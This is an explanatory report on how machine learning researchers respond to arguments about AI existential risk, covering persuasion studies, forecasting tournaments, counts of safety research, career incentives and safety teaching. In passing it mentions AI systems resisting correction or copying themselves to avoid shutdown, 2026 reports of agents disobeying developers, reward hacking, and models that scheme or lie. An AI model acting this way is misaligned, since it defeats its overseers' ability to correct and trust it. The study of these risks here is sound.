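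The researchers preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's essays, including those on emergent abilities and deceptive alignment, ranked highest, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman. Texts from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell came next. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both then at Open Philanthropy, came last, although many people in effective altruism admire them. In their comments, the researchers often objected to philosophical approaches, to an emphasis on fear and to speculation without data.

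The texts differed in what they claimed as well as in how they were written. Steinhardt's main point is that larger models will behave in unexpected ways, which few machine learning researchers would dispute. His series spends little time on existential risk, which is Carlsmith's whole subject. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because he asked them to accept less. Reputation could also have mattered, since the same sentence may seem insightful from a respected machine learning professor but speculative from an unknown philosopher.

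Suppose Ruth reads Steinhardt's essays, enjoys them and recommends them to her students. She already agreed with their point that new abilities can appear suddenly, and her estimate of extinction risk stays at 1 percent. Then she reads Carlsmith's report. She finds it long and irritating and disagrees with two of the premises, but she can't fault the point about systems resisting correction, and she raises her estimate to 3 percent. Steinhardt would score much higher in Gates and Burns's ratings, although Carlsmith did more to change her mind and neither changed her research.

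Liking a text, agreeing with it, changing one's probability estimate and changing one's work are therefore separate outcomes, and each is weak evidence of the next. An advocate who chose texts only by their ratings might choose ones that never mention the risk. Likeable texts can still be useful if they lead people to read further, but the pilot study did not track whether its readers did.

### An hour of conversation

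Gates's interviews went further than the ratings, because Gates presented the arguments in person and answered objections. Gates later asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

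Some researchers appeared to change their minds during the conversation. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to do all human jobs would never exist, and nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might arrive. The analysts checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later, which suggests that these four had reconsidered.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

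The question about lasting effects did not measure whether people had become more worried. Among the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the others. Some of the others may have accepted the argument later, and some may have remembered the conversation mainly because it gave them clearer reasons to disagree.

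Interest in alignment research also didn't reliably predict action. Thirteen people had told Gates they might be interested in working on it, but none of them reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did report new actions had either said no to such work or not discussed it with Gates. The numbers are small enough that this pattern could be chance, and "new actions" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have done something new anyway.

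The sample probably favoured people open to the subject, even though the invitation did not mention AI safety. Gates wrote that the response rate was very low, which biased the sample towards friendly people. One person also sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of that work. The interviews show that an hour of discussion can stay with a researcher for months, but not how often this would happen across the field.

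### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) directly measured changes in an audience's views, including their probability estimates, at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and others, before the audience asked questions.

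About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Each time, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

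| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The next least familiar group had 15 members, and its 12-point rise came from nine of them, who moved up by an average of 20 points each. That is roughly one range, since the middle ranges are 20 points wide, so someone who went from 59 to 61 percent would count as having moved 20 points.

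None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts may have found some of the counterarguments more persuasive, such as the argument that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The numbers are too small to support much more. If each expert had a 22 percent chance of moving up, the same as for people who knew a great deal, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten did (0.78<sup>10</sup>). The "experts" were also people who thought they knew the arguments about existential risk extremely well, not necessarily people who worked in machine learning. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

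The audience's opinions before the talk are evidence against the claim that unfamiliarity explains doubt. At the start, people who knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than those who knew them a little. By the end, the newcomers were more worried than the people who already knew the arguments well. However, everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and newcomers who found the idea silly probably didn't come.

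The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. People answered the same questions twice in one evening, the second time just after hearing a well-known advocate, and some may have felt they were supposed to give higher answers. The surveys were anonymous, which would reduce this pressure but not remove it. The study did not survey the audience again weeks later.

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares regard the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a lively, misleading talk could have the same effect, since people often feel surer about an unfamiliar subject after hearing a good speaker.

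### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave people much more time. Between June and October, its forecasters, about 30 of them AI experts, made predictions about various threats to humanity. They worked alone and in teams, and explained their forecasts in writing. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped others to be more accurate. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say.

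In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The specialists' final forecast of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. The AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

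The two sides agreed more about what to do. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided a hypothetical extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the threats. The superforecasters did this despite putting the risk of extinction below 1 percent, perhaps because they thought the problem was neglected. Advocates of more safety research may therefore not need to change anyone's estimate of the risk, though dividing hypothetical resources is much easier than changing one's own research.

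Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about the distant future, where they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other forecasters were. The difference between the long-run and short-run forecasts fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the danger did lie mostly in the long run.

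A follow-up in April and May 2023 tested more directly whether the two sides simply failed to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts and other specialists who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

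| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by a fifth, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. These changes were equal relative to where each group began, but in percentage points the concerned group's was 250 times as large. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

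By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, at least among these 22 people. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90 percent chance that it would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

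The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to general assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be dangerous. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to make predictions.

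One reader commented on the results that if an argument doesn't persuade capable people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual reasons for distrusting long arguments. This is a fair challenge. But the sceptics' arguments also left the concerned group far above 0.12 percent, and superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next few years. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned ones. People with such settled views are harder to persuade than someone like Ruth.

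Such stalemates also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34 percent reported some change in belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results to discuss, whereas the forecasters mostly had arguments.

New results might also have changed the sceptics' minds, since they said they would revise their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. The 2026 reports of agents disobeying their developers are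 closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, although breaking a rule to finish a task is still far short of being able to survive without developers.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned many machine learning researchers to hear either the case for existential risk or something else, then checked what they believed and did months later, though such an experiment is feasible.

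The organisers would invite a random sample of recent conference authors, pay them, and describe the subject only as the future of AI. They would first ask for opinions and probabilities, including some unrelated to extinction to make the purpose less obvious. Then they would randomly assign participants to five groups. Four would read a case for existential risk, in either a technical or a philosophical style, under the name of either a machine learning professor or a philosopher. Both versions would make the same claims, unlike the texts in Gates and Burns's pilot. The professor and the philosopher would write both texts together, so that either name could truthfully appear alone on either text. The fifth group would read an equally long article about another topic in AI.

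This way of separating the message from the messenger has worked in research on conspiracy theories. Earlier studies had found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in them, but it was unclear whether the facts or the chatbot's apparent neutrality caused this. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that the conversations still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. If researchers found the same text on AI risk less convincing under the philosopher's name, they would be responding partly to status. If only the style mattered, advocates could make the same claims more convincing by rewriting their essays.

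Right after reading, participants would rate how much they liked the text and how far they agreed with each premise. They would also answer a few comprehension questions, such as whether the argument requires machines to be conscious, to separate people who reject the argument from those who have misunderstood it. Six months later, a different team would ask for the same probabilities without mentioning the text, which would reduce the pressure to give the expected answer. The organisers would also look for changes in participants' work using evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory, such as applications for a small safety grant offered to everyone and the subjects of their papers over the next two years.

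Detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two texts, with the same 80 percent chance as before, would take about 250 people in each group. Changes in work are rarer and harder to detect. Suppose 10 percent of people would apply for the grant anyway, and reading the argument raised this to 15 percent. Comparing the four argument groups combined with the control group would then require about 520 people in the control group, or roughly 1,520 in total. If 15 percent of those invited took part, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and two-thirds of them stayed until the end, the organisers would need to send about 15,000 invitations, fewer than the more than 18,000 that AI Impacts sent.

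Another group of 250 could read a version with a serious flaw, such as assuming without argument that people would never notice a dangerous system. If these readers became as worried as the others, the experiment would show that researchers can be persuaded, but not that they were weighing the argument. If they noticed the flaw and became no more worried, a rise in concern in the other groups would be much stronger evidence that those readers had weighed the argument.

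## From agreeing that a problem matters to working on it

Researchers can accept an argument about AI risk and still see no special reason to work on the problem. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues report that 41 percent called this a very important problem and another 13 percent placed it among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems.

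The 2022 answers followed the same pattern. Ratings of the problem's importance, difficulty and urgency had all risen since 2016, so opinion was moving towards working on it now, but by October 2023 most respondents still did not favour doing so. Most wanted society to give safety research more priority, but safety research covers much more than Russell's problem.

### Comparing two projects

The value of working on a problem depends on more than its importance. It also depends on tractability (how much progress one more group could make), urgency (how much better it is to do the work now than later) and personal fit (how good this particular researcher would be at it). Suppose Ruth can give a year of her group's time either to recognising strong accents or to Russell's problem, by testing how models come to pursue the wrong goals. Her estimates, which are invented, look like this:

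| | Strong accents | Russell's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: value of solving the whole problem | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tractability: share that one more average group would solve in a year | 1% | 0.02% |
| Urgency: value of a year's work now, compared with a year at the best time | 100% | 50% |
| Fit: Ruth's output, compared with an average group's | 2 | 0.5 |
| Value of Ruth's year (the product) | 2 | 0.5 |

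Ruth thinks Russell's problem is a hundred times as important, yet she would do four times as much good by working on accents.

Without the row for fit, both products are 1. A researcher with these estimates would tell AI Impacts that the problem was very important, harder than other problems and about as valuable to work on today, so the survey's answers are consistent with one another. A new doctoral student who has no speciality to give up, and who may have taken a course on safety, could reasonably choose either project.

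Persuading Ruth that the risk is greater might not change her work. If she doubled her estimate of the problem's importance, a year on it would be worth 1, only half as much as a year on accents. If instead better language models let her run experiments that used to be impossible, and this made the problem five times as tractable, the year would be worth 2.5 and she should switch.

Yoshua Bengio (2026) suggests a less flattering reason for not moving to safety work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. A low estimate of urgency can therefore be an excuse, though the survey can't measure how often it is. People whose jobs depend on safety research, in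 turn, have a motive to overestimate the urgency.

### Counting safety research

How much safety research there is depends heavily on what one counts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, used machine learning to find about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output of safety articles grew by 312 percent over the period, but AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO counts work directly related to making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects in real-world conditions, which might well include Ruth's research on accents.

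*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition, which includes misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems but puts fairness and ordinary reliability in other categories. A language model applied this definition to the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019.

| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share of papers |
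|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, all AI research | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2023 | 215 | 0.9% |
| Three conferences | 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

ETO's total for roughly the same years is about two hundred times as large. The narrow definition gives the highest share in the table only because the 2026 figure is more recent and covers elite conferences.

Much of this work makes sense to people who reject the argument for existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers that had a clear safety motivation and lessons beyond a single application. When they sorted these papers by the kind of risk addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images,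 and the smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes whether an agent would let people correct it.

The review shows that a researcher can have a whole career in safety without a view on extinction. It is a less reliable guide to the make-up of the field, because one of its search terms, "robust", brings in a great deal of ordinary statistics, and the search left out the online forums where people worried about extinction often publish. The search also ended in November 2023, while about nine-tenths of the safety papers in the conference count date from 2024 or later. Finally, a researcher who worries about extinction may still write a paper that never mentions it.

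Counts of people vary just as much. Organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, about 600 of them in technical research, compared with an estimate of 400 in 2022. The 2025 total includes only about 25 people at OpenAI and misses many university researchers who work on safety without using the label. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe at four companies, or 3.4 percent of their employees, with around 200 at OpenAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff eightfold in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from which jobs each count includes.

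Companies' publications are an even worse guide to what their staff do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of research on three companies' websites, and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers replied that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. They also pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore spend very little on safety and still publish mostly safety research.

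Funding totals have the same problem. A narrow total would include only grants from foundations concerned about extinction, while a broad one would add government programmes on safe robots and the cost of company safety teams. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, they would add about $370 million a year. A single decision can also change the total. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to his non-profit, LawZero, in October 2026.

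### What researchers gain

Ruth's table leaves out what she would personally gain. Her field has a standard benchmark, the share of words that a system gets wrong, and a student who cuts it from 8 to 7 percent has enough for a paper. Reviewers have no comparable number for whether a model will accept being shut down. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, recommends creating shared benchmarks and competitions for safety.

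Benchmarks can also misdirect safety research. The same report criticizes studies of attacks on vision systems because they often allow only image changes below a fixed mathematical limit, whereas real cameras have to work in rain and fog. Researchers may favor these small changes partly because they are easy to score. Adversarial robustness, the subfield that studies such attacks, was the largest category of safety research in the conference count from 2020 to 2022.

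Safety papers make up 8.3 percent of the papers accepted at the leading conferences, so reviewers do not seem to be keeping them out. Reviewers could still be rejecting safety papers at a higher rate than others, which somebody could check at ICLR because it publishes its rejected submissions. Safety research also seems to be well cited. ETO found an average of 28 citations per safety article, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, although a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal.

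Grants can draw researchers into safety work without changing their opinions. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, run with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures, selected projects in 2023 and 2024. Most of the researchers it chose came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software) or work on computer-controlled machines. They could apply for safety funding with the methods they already used, while Ruth would have to learn new ones.

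Industry rewards some kinds of safety and neglects others. *Science of Safe AI* argues that safety is hard to turn into profit, so governments should pay academics to study it. Job advertisements offer limited evidence of companies' priorities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. But advertisements show only which roles a company wants to fill, and a company with more customers needs more salespeople whatever it thinks of safety.

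Safety also has commercial uses. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment research, and customers pay for the result. A reputation for safety can also help with hiring. Fortune (2025) suggested this in describing Jan Leike's 2024 move to Anthropic from OpenAI, which he had criticised for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Companies may give less attention to problems when solving them would neither improve the product nor attract staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies mostly studied how models perform in isolation from their use, and left research on bias to academics. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or legal liability. But the figure for academics was 6 percent, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation.

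### Safety as ordinary engineering

Advocates can use these incentives by presenting safety as ordinary engineering. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-written by Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, among others, used a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess because its reward depended on not seeing any. The paper acknowledged more extreme scenarios but argued that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking them.

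Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a later workshop intended to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers grouped topics by technical task. They placed both fairness and reward hacking under "specification", which means defining what a system is for. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

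By February 2025 the engineering approach had its own government programme. The National Science Foundation's workshop, which Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, called for making safety a "first-class design objective" in learning algorithms, which had traditionally been designed mainly for accuracy. Participants' definitions of safety ranged from keeping a drone from hitting the ceiling to avoiding "catastrophic failures". The report's executive summary makes the case for safety without mentioning extinction.

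Presenting safety work without tying it to existential risk lets sceptics take part and reduces the reputational risk for everyone else. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that linking the two may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures. They did not test for these effects, but their review of 383 papers suggests that many researchers could feel excluded.

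Critics object that an engineering appeal draws people to problems that matter less for extinction. Suppose an appeal about extinction brings 20 researchers into safety, 15 of whom study loss of control, while an engineering appeal brings in 200, 10 of whom study it. The engineering appeal recruits ten times as many people but a third fewer who study loss of control. It would do better than the first only if more than 7.5 percent of its recruits (15 of 200) chose that subject.

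The conference count gives some idea of how much safety research is relevant to extinction. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine are about "control", which means keeping a system safe even if it is working against its developers. Together they make up less than 2 percent. That estimate is too low, because each paper went into only one subfield. Some of the 657 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, could help detect deception. Much control research also appears outside conferences. The people who made the count wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but gave up because language models judged it poorly and even people could disagree.

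The objection is strongest when an engineering appeal takes people or money away from work on loss of control. If the 200 recruits would otherwise have worked on advertising, the ten who study loss of control are a gain, and the other 190 may still prevent accidents.

### Why the field grew

The number of safety papers at the three conferences was 111 times as large in 2026 as in 2019. The total number of papers was only 4.4 times as large, so most of the increase came from safety's share of papers, which grew 25-fold. The share rose slowly from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023, then jumped to 4.2 percent in 2024.

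Changes in researchers' opinions don't explain this timing well. Support for giving safety research more priority rose most between 2016 and 2022, when safety papers were still at most 1 percent of the total. It rose by only two points between 2022 and 2023, just before the jump in safety papers, while researchers' average estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes fell. Earlier changes of opinion may have contributed to the jump, and opinions may have changed after October 2023. But researchers evidently did not need to become more pessimistic to start writing more about safety.

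More capable models are a better explanation. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, so they had about a year after ChatGPT's release for new projects. Interpretability also overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, and research on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Most of this work needs a capable model to experiment on. In terms of Ruth's table, better models made safety research more tractable, and perhaps more urgent, without necessarily making it seem more important.

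ChatGPT led Bengio to realise that AI systems nobody could control were much closer than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. Advances in capability and changes in opinion are therefore not entirely separate explanations for why researchers start working on AI risk, because a new model can change their view of the risk as well as give them something to study.

Established safety organisations and funders did not directly pay for most of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Over 80 percent of the additional papers therefore had no such link, even allowing for the roughly 10 percent of affiliations that the search may have missed. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other foundation but only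 about 5 percent of the total.

Funders may have helped indirectly, by paying for workshops or for the early papers that others built on. Ordinary government grants may also have mattered, but the search covered only specialist funders. The pattern across countries suggests that American philanthropy was not the main cause, at least for safety in the broad sense. ETO reports that the number of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China from 2019 to 2024. However, ETO counts only articles in English, and Chinese researchers may have published more in English on every subject.

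Regulation came too late to have started the growth, since California passed its law on the most advanced models in 2025, after the share had already jumped. Governments may do more to sustain it, because rules that require testing create jobs for people who can design tests. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 partly to encourage public and private investment that would help safety research keep pace with AI's capabilities.

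Some of the growth may also come from relabeling. The language model used for the count classified papers by their titles and abstracts alone, so if "safety" became fashionable, work that would have been described as "reliability" in 2019 might have been counted as safety in 2026. Someone could check this by asking judges to classify papers from both years using only the methods and results.

### Where concerned researchers should work

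Researchers who already work on reducing the danger can still disagree about where to do that work. On 8 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bengio called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public.

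Many people with similar fears have stayed, including the Anthropic staff who publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon described colleagues who are almost resigned to the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Staying is reasonable if the race will continue at the same speed whatever they do. Bengio rejects that assumption and insists that each of them has a choice.

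The disagreement depends partly on how easily companies could replace the people who left. If a company could quickly hire someone almost as good, a departure would do little harm inside the company and would give another organisation a skilled researcher, but it would not slow the race. If the company could not, it might slow down, as Bengio hopes, or continue at the same speed with weaker safety work. We can only guess which would happen, and the answer may depend on whether a few people leave or several hundred do.

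Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because LawZero wants to hire such people. That is a reason to check his argument, though he could reasonably reply that he founded LawZero because he believes it.

Some researchers have chosen a position between the two. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and announces a move to the independent evaluator METR. An evaluator does not have to help sell the next model, but it needs the companies' cooperation to examine that model before release.

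The best place to work also depends on the project. Someone who monitors unreleased models for signs of deception would lose access to them by leaving the company. Researchers who study the inner workings of models that anyone can download have less reason to stay, because they could do much of the same work at a university.

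## What machine learning courses teach about safety

Many American computing students can graduate without studying AI. In 2024 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, surveyed 149 large departments, and 56 replied. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 percent of the 56 did not require an AI course for their general computing degree. Asked about the main obstacle to teaching more AI, 95 percent named a shortage of instructors.

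There appears to be no representative count of courses on AI safety. The closest is a study of degree requirements, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026). They searched the websites of 569 universities, which produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates, and by April 2026 had found 73 majors and 89 minors in AI. Of the 66 majors and 87 minors whose full requirements they could read, 25 majors (38 percent) and 21 minors (24 percent) required a course on the ethics of AI.

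These figures give little information about safety teaching. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 categories, including robotics and computer vision but not safety, so a required safety course would presumably have been classed as "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI". They also did not analyse electives individually, and most courses devoted to safety are electives.

### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

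About every ten years, professional societies issue guidelines for computer science degrees. The latest version, CS2023, comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI. Its *Body of Knowledge* sets out 270 hours of teaching that every computer science student should receive, and 12 of those hours are about AI:

| AI topic | Hours for every student |
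|---|---|
| Machine learning | 4 |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 |
| Fundamental issues | 2 |
| Search | 2 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 |

The three hours on applications and societal impact have to cover an application of AI, an overview of systems such as ChatGPT, and AI's effects on society. The last part has six topics: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight (together with regulation), and sustainability. If a lecturer gave each part an hour and divided the last hour evenly among its topics, human autonomy, oversight and regulation would together get ten minutes.

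The AI part of the guidelines does not list alignment, loss of control or existential risk, even as optional topics. Some of the required topics are related, including what a goal-based agent is, how machine learning can have unintended consequences, and why it is important to understand what a model is doing. Optional material on robotics includes autonomous weapons and human control. A lecturer could use this material to teach a class on existential risk, but could also cover all of it without mentioning the subject.

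Suppose Ruth, the speech-recognition researcher, adopts the sample machine learning course in the guidelines, which has 44 hours, including four on applications and societal impact. She could spend most of those four on speech recognisers that fail people with strong accents. Her students would learn about biased data, fairness and the limits of testing, which would help them make AI work safely for everyone, but they would learn nothing about systems that resist correction.

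The guidelines are weak evidence of what universities teach. Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying them as a whole. The guidelines date from 2023 and advise teachers to keep up with newer developments in AI, so a lecturer who adds a class on misaligned agents is following their advice. Students may also discuss AI in the 18 hours the guidelines set aside for society, ethics and the profession.

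### Safety inside other courses

Teachers can cover safety in an embedded module, which is a class or assignment inside a course on something else. ACM (2025) recommends teaching ethical subjects this way rather than in a separate session. In its example, students learn how decision trees work, apply them to a land-use problem, and then assess what the results would mean for people and the environment.

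*The AI Policy Module* (2025) describes a module on the development, use and oversight of new AI technologies. Its designers first tried it in an introductory machine learning course, then adapted it for a graduate course on computing ethics and added an assignment on AI regulation to show that technical exercises can teach ethics. Oversight is relevant to loss of control, but the designers' stated aim was to teach ethics and policy.

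Ethics entered AI teaching well before the recent interest in existential risk. In 2017 Emanuelle Burton and colleagues argued that students should learn to judge the effects of AI as well as build it, in areas such as health care, finance and criminal justice. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues cite that argument as a forerunner of their 2025 study, *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, one of the few to compare AI syllabuses across universities.

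Andrews and colleagues collected 24 syllabuses, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 American institutions. They asked a language model to score each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria, playing the roles of an instructor, a department head, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. The criteria covered inclusive teaching and the treatment of fairness, including whether the course's aims were connected to algorithmic fairness.

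The study can't show how common safety teaching is, because it was not designed to measure it. Andrews and colleagues searched for syllabuses with phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", which would miss most courses on alignment. A lecture on loss of control would probably not have raised a course's score either. The sample is also small and consists mostly of syllabuses publicly available online.

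Some universities teach AI safety and fairness separately on purpose. *AI Safety & Alignment*, a graduate course at Princeton, leaves out fairness because other courses there cover it. Students may therefore study alignment without studying discrimination, or the reverse.

### A semester at Harvard

Stand-alone courses on safety are new. According to *About This Course* (2024), one university course on alignment was, as far as its teacher knew, only the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university. All but one of the others had begun within the previous six months.

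Harvard offered its first AI safety course, *CS 2881R*, in autumn 2025. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught the course and disclosed his OpenAI job on the course page as a possible conflict of interest. The course was scheduled for 13 weekly sessions of two and three-quarter hours, and in most weeks a group of students was to present an experiment.

| Date | Topic | Planned student experiment |
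|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction | Train a model on the answers of a well-behaved one, then test it on other tasks |
| 11 September | How developers train language models | Find out which famous name, in the prompt "You are X", gives the best test scores |
| 18 September | Attacks on models, and security | One team tries to break a model's safeguards while another studies its defences |
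| 25 September | Written rules for models' behaviour | Test whether a model follows its rules in different subjects |
| 2 October | Content policies | Compare open and closed models |
| 9 October | Recursive self-improvement | Undecided, perhaps whether skill at coding requires broad abilities |
| 16 October | Capabilities versus safety | None listed |
| 23 October | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Show how impossible tasks or conflicting aims lead models to lie |
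| 30 October | Economic effects | Undecided |
| 6 November | Interpretability | Undecided |
| 13 November | Emotional reliance and persuasion | Undecided |
| 20 November | Military and surveillance uses | Undecided |
| 4 December | Possible futures of AI | Presentations of final projects |

None of the sessions has existential risk in its title. Three of the 13, or 23 percent, come close, covering recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), scheming and possible futures. That share probably overstates the time spent on existential risk, because student presentations took up part of the last session and reward hacking also matters to engineers who never think about extinction.

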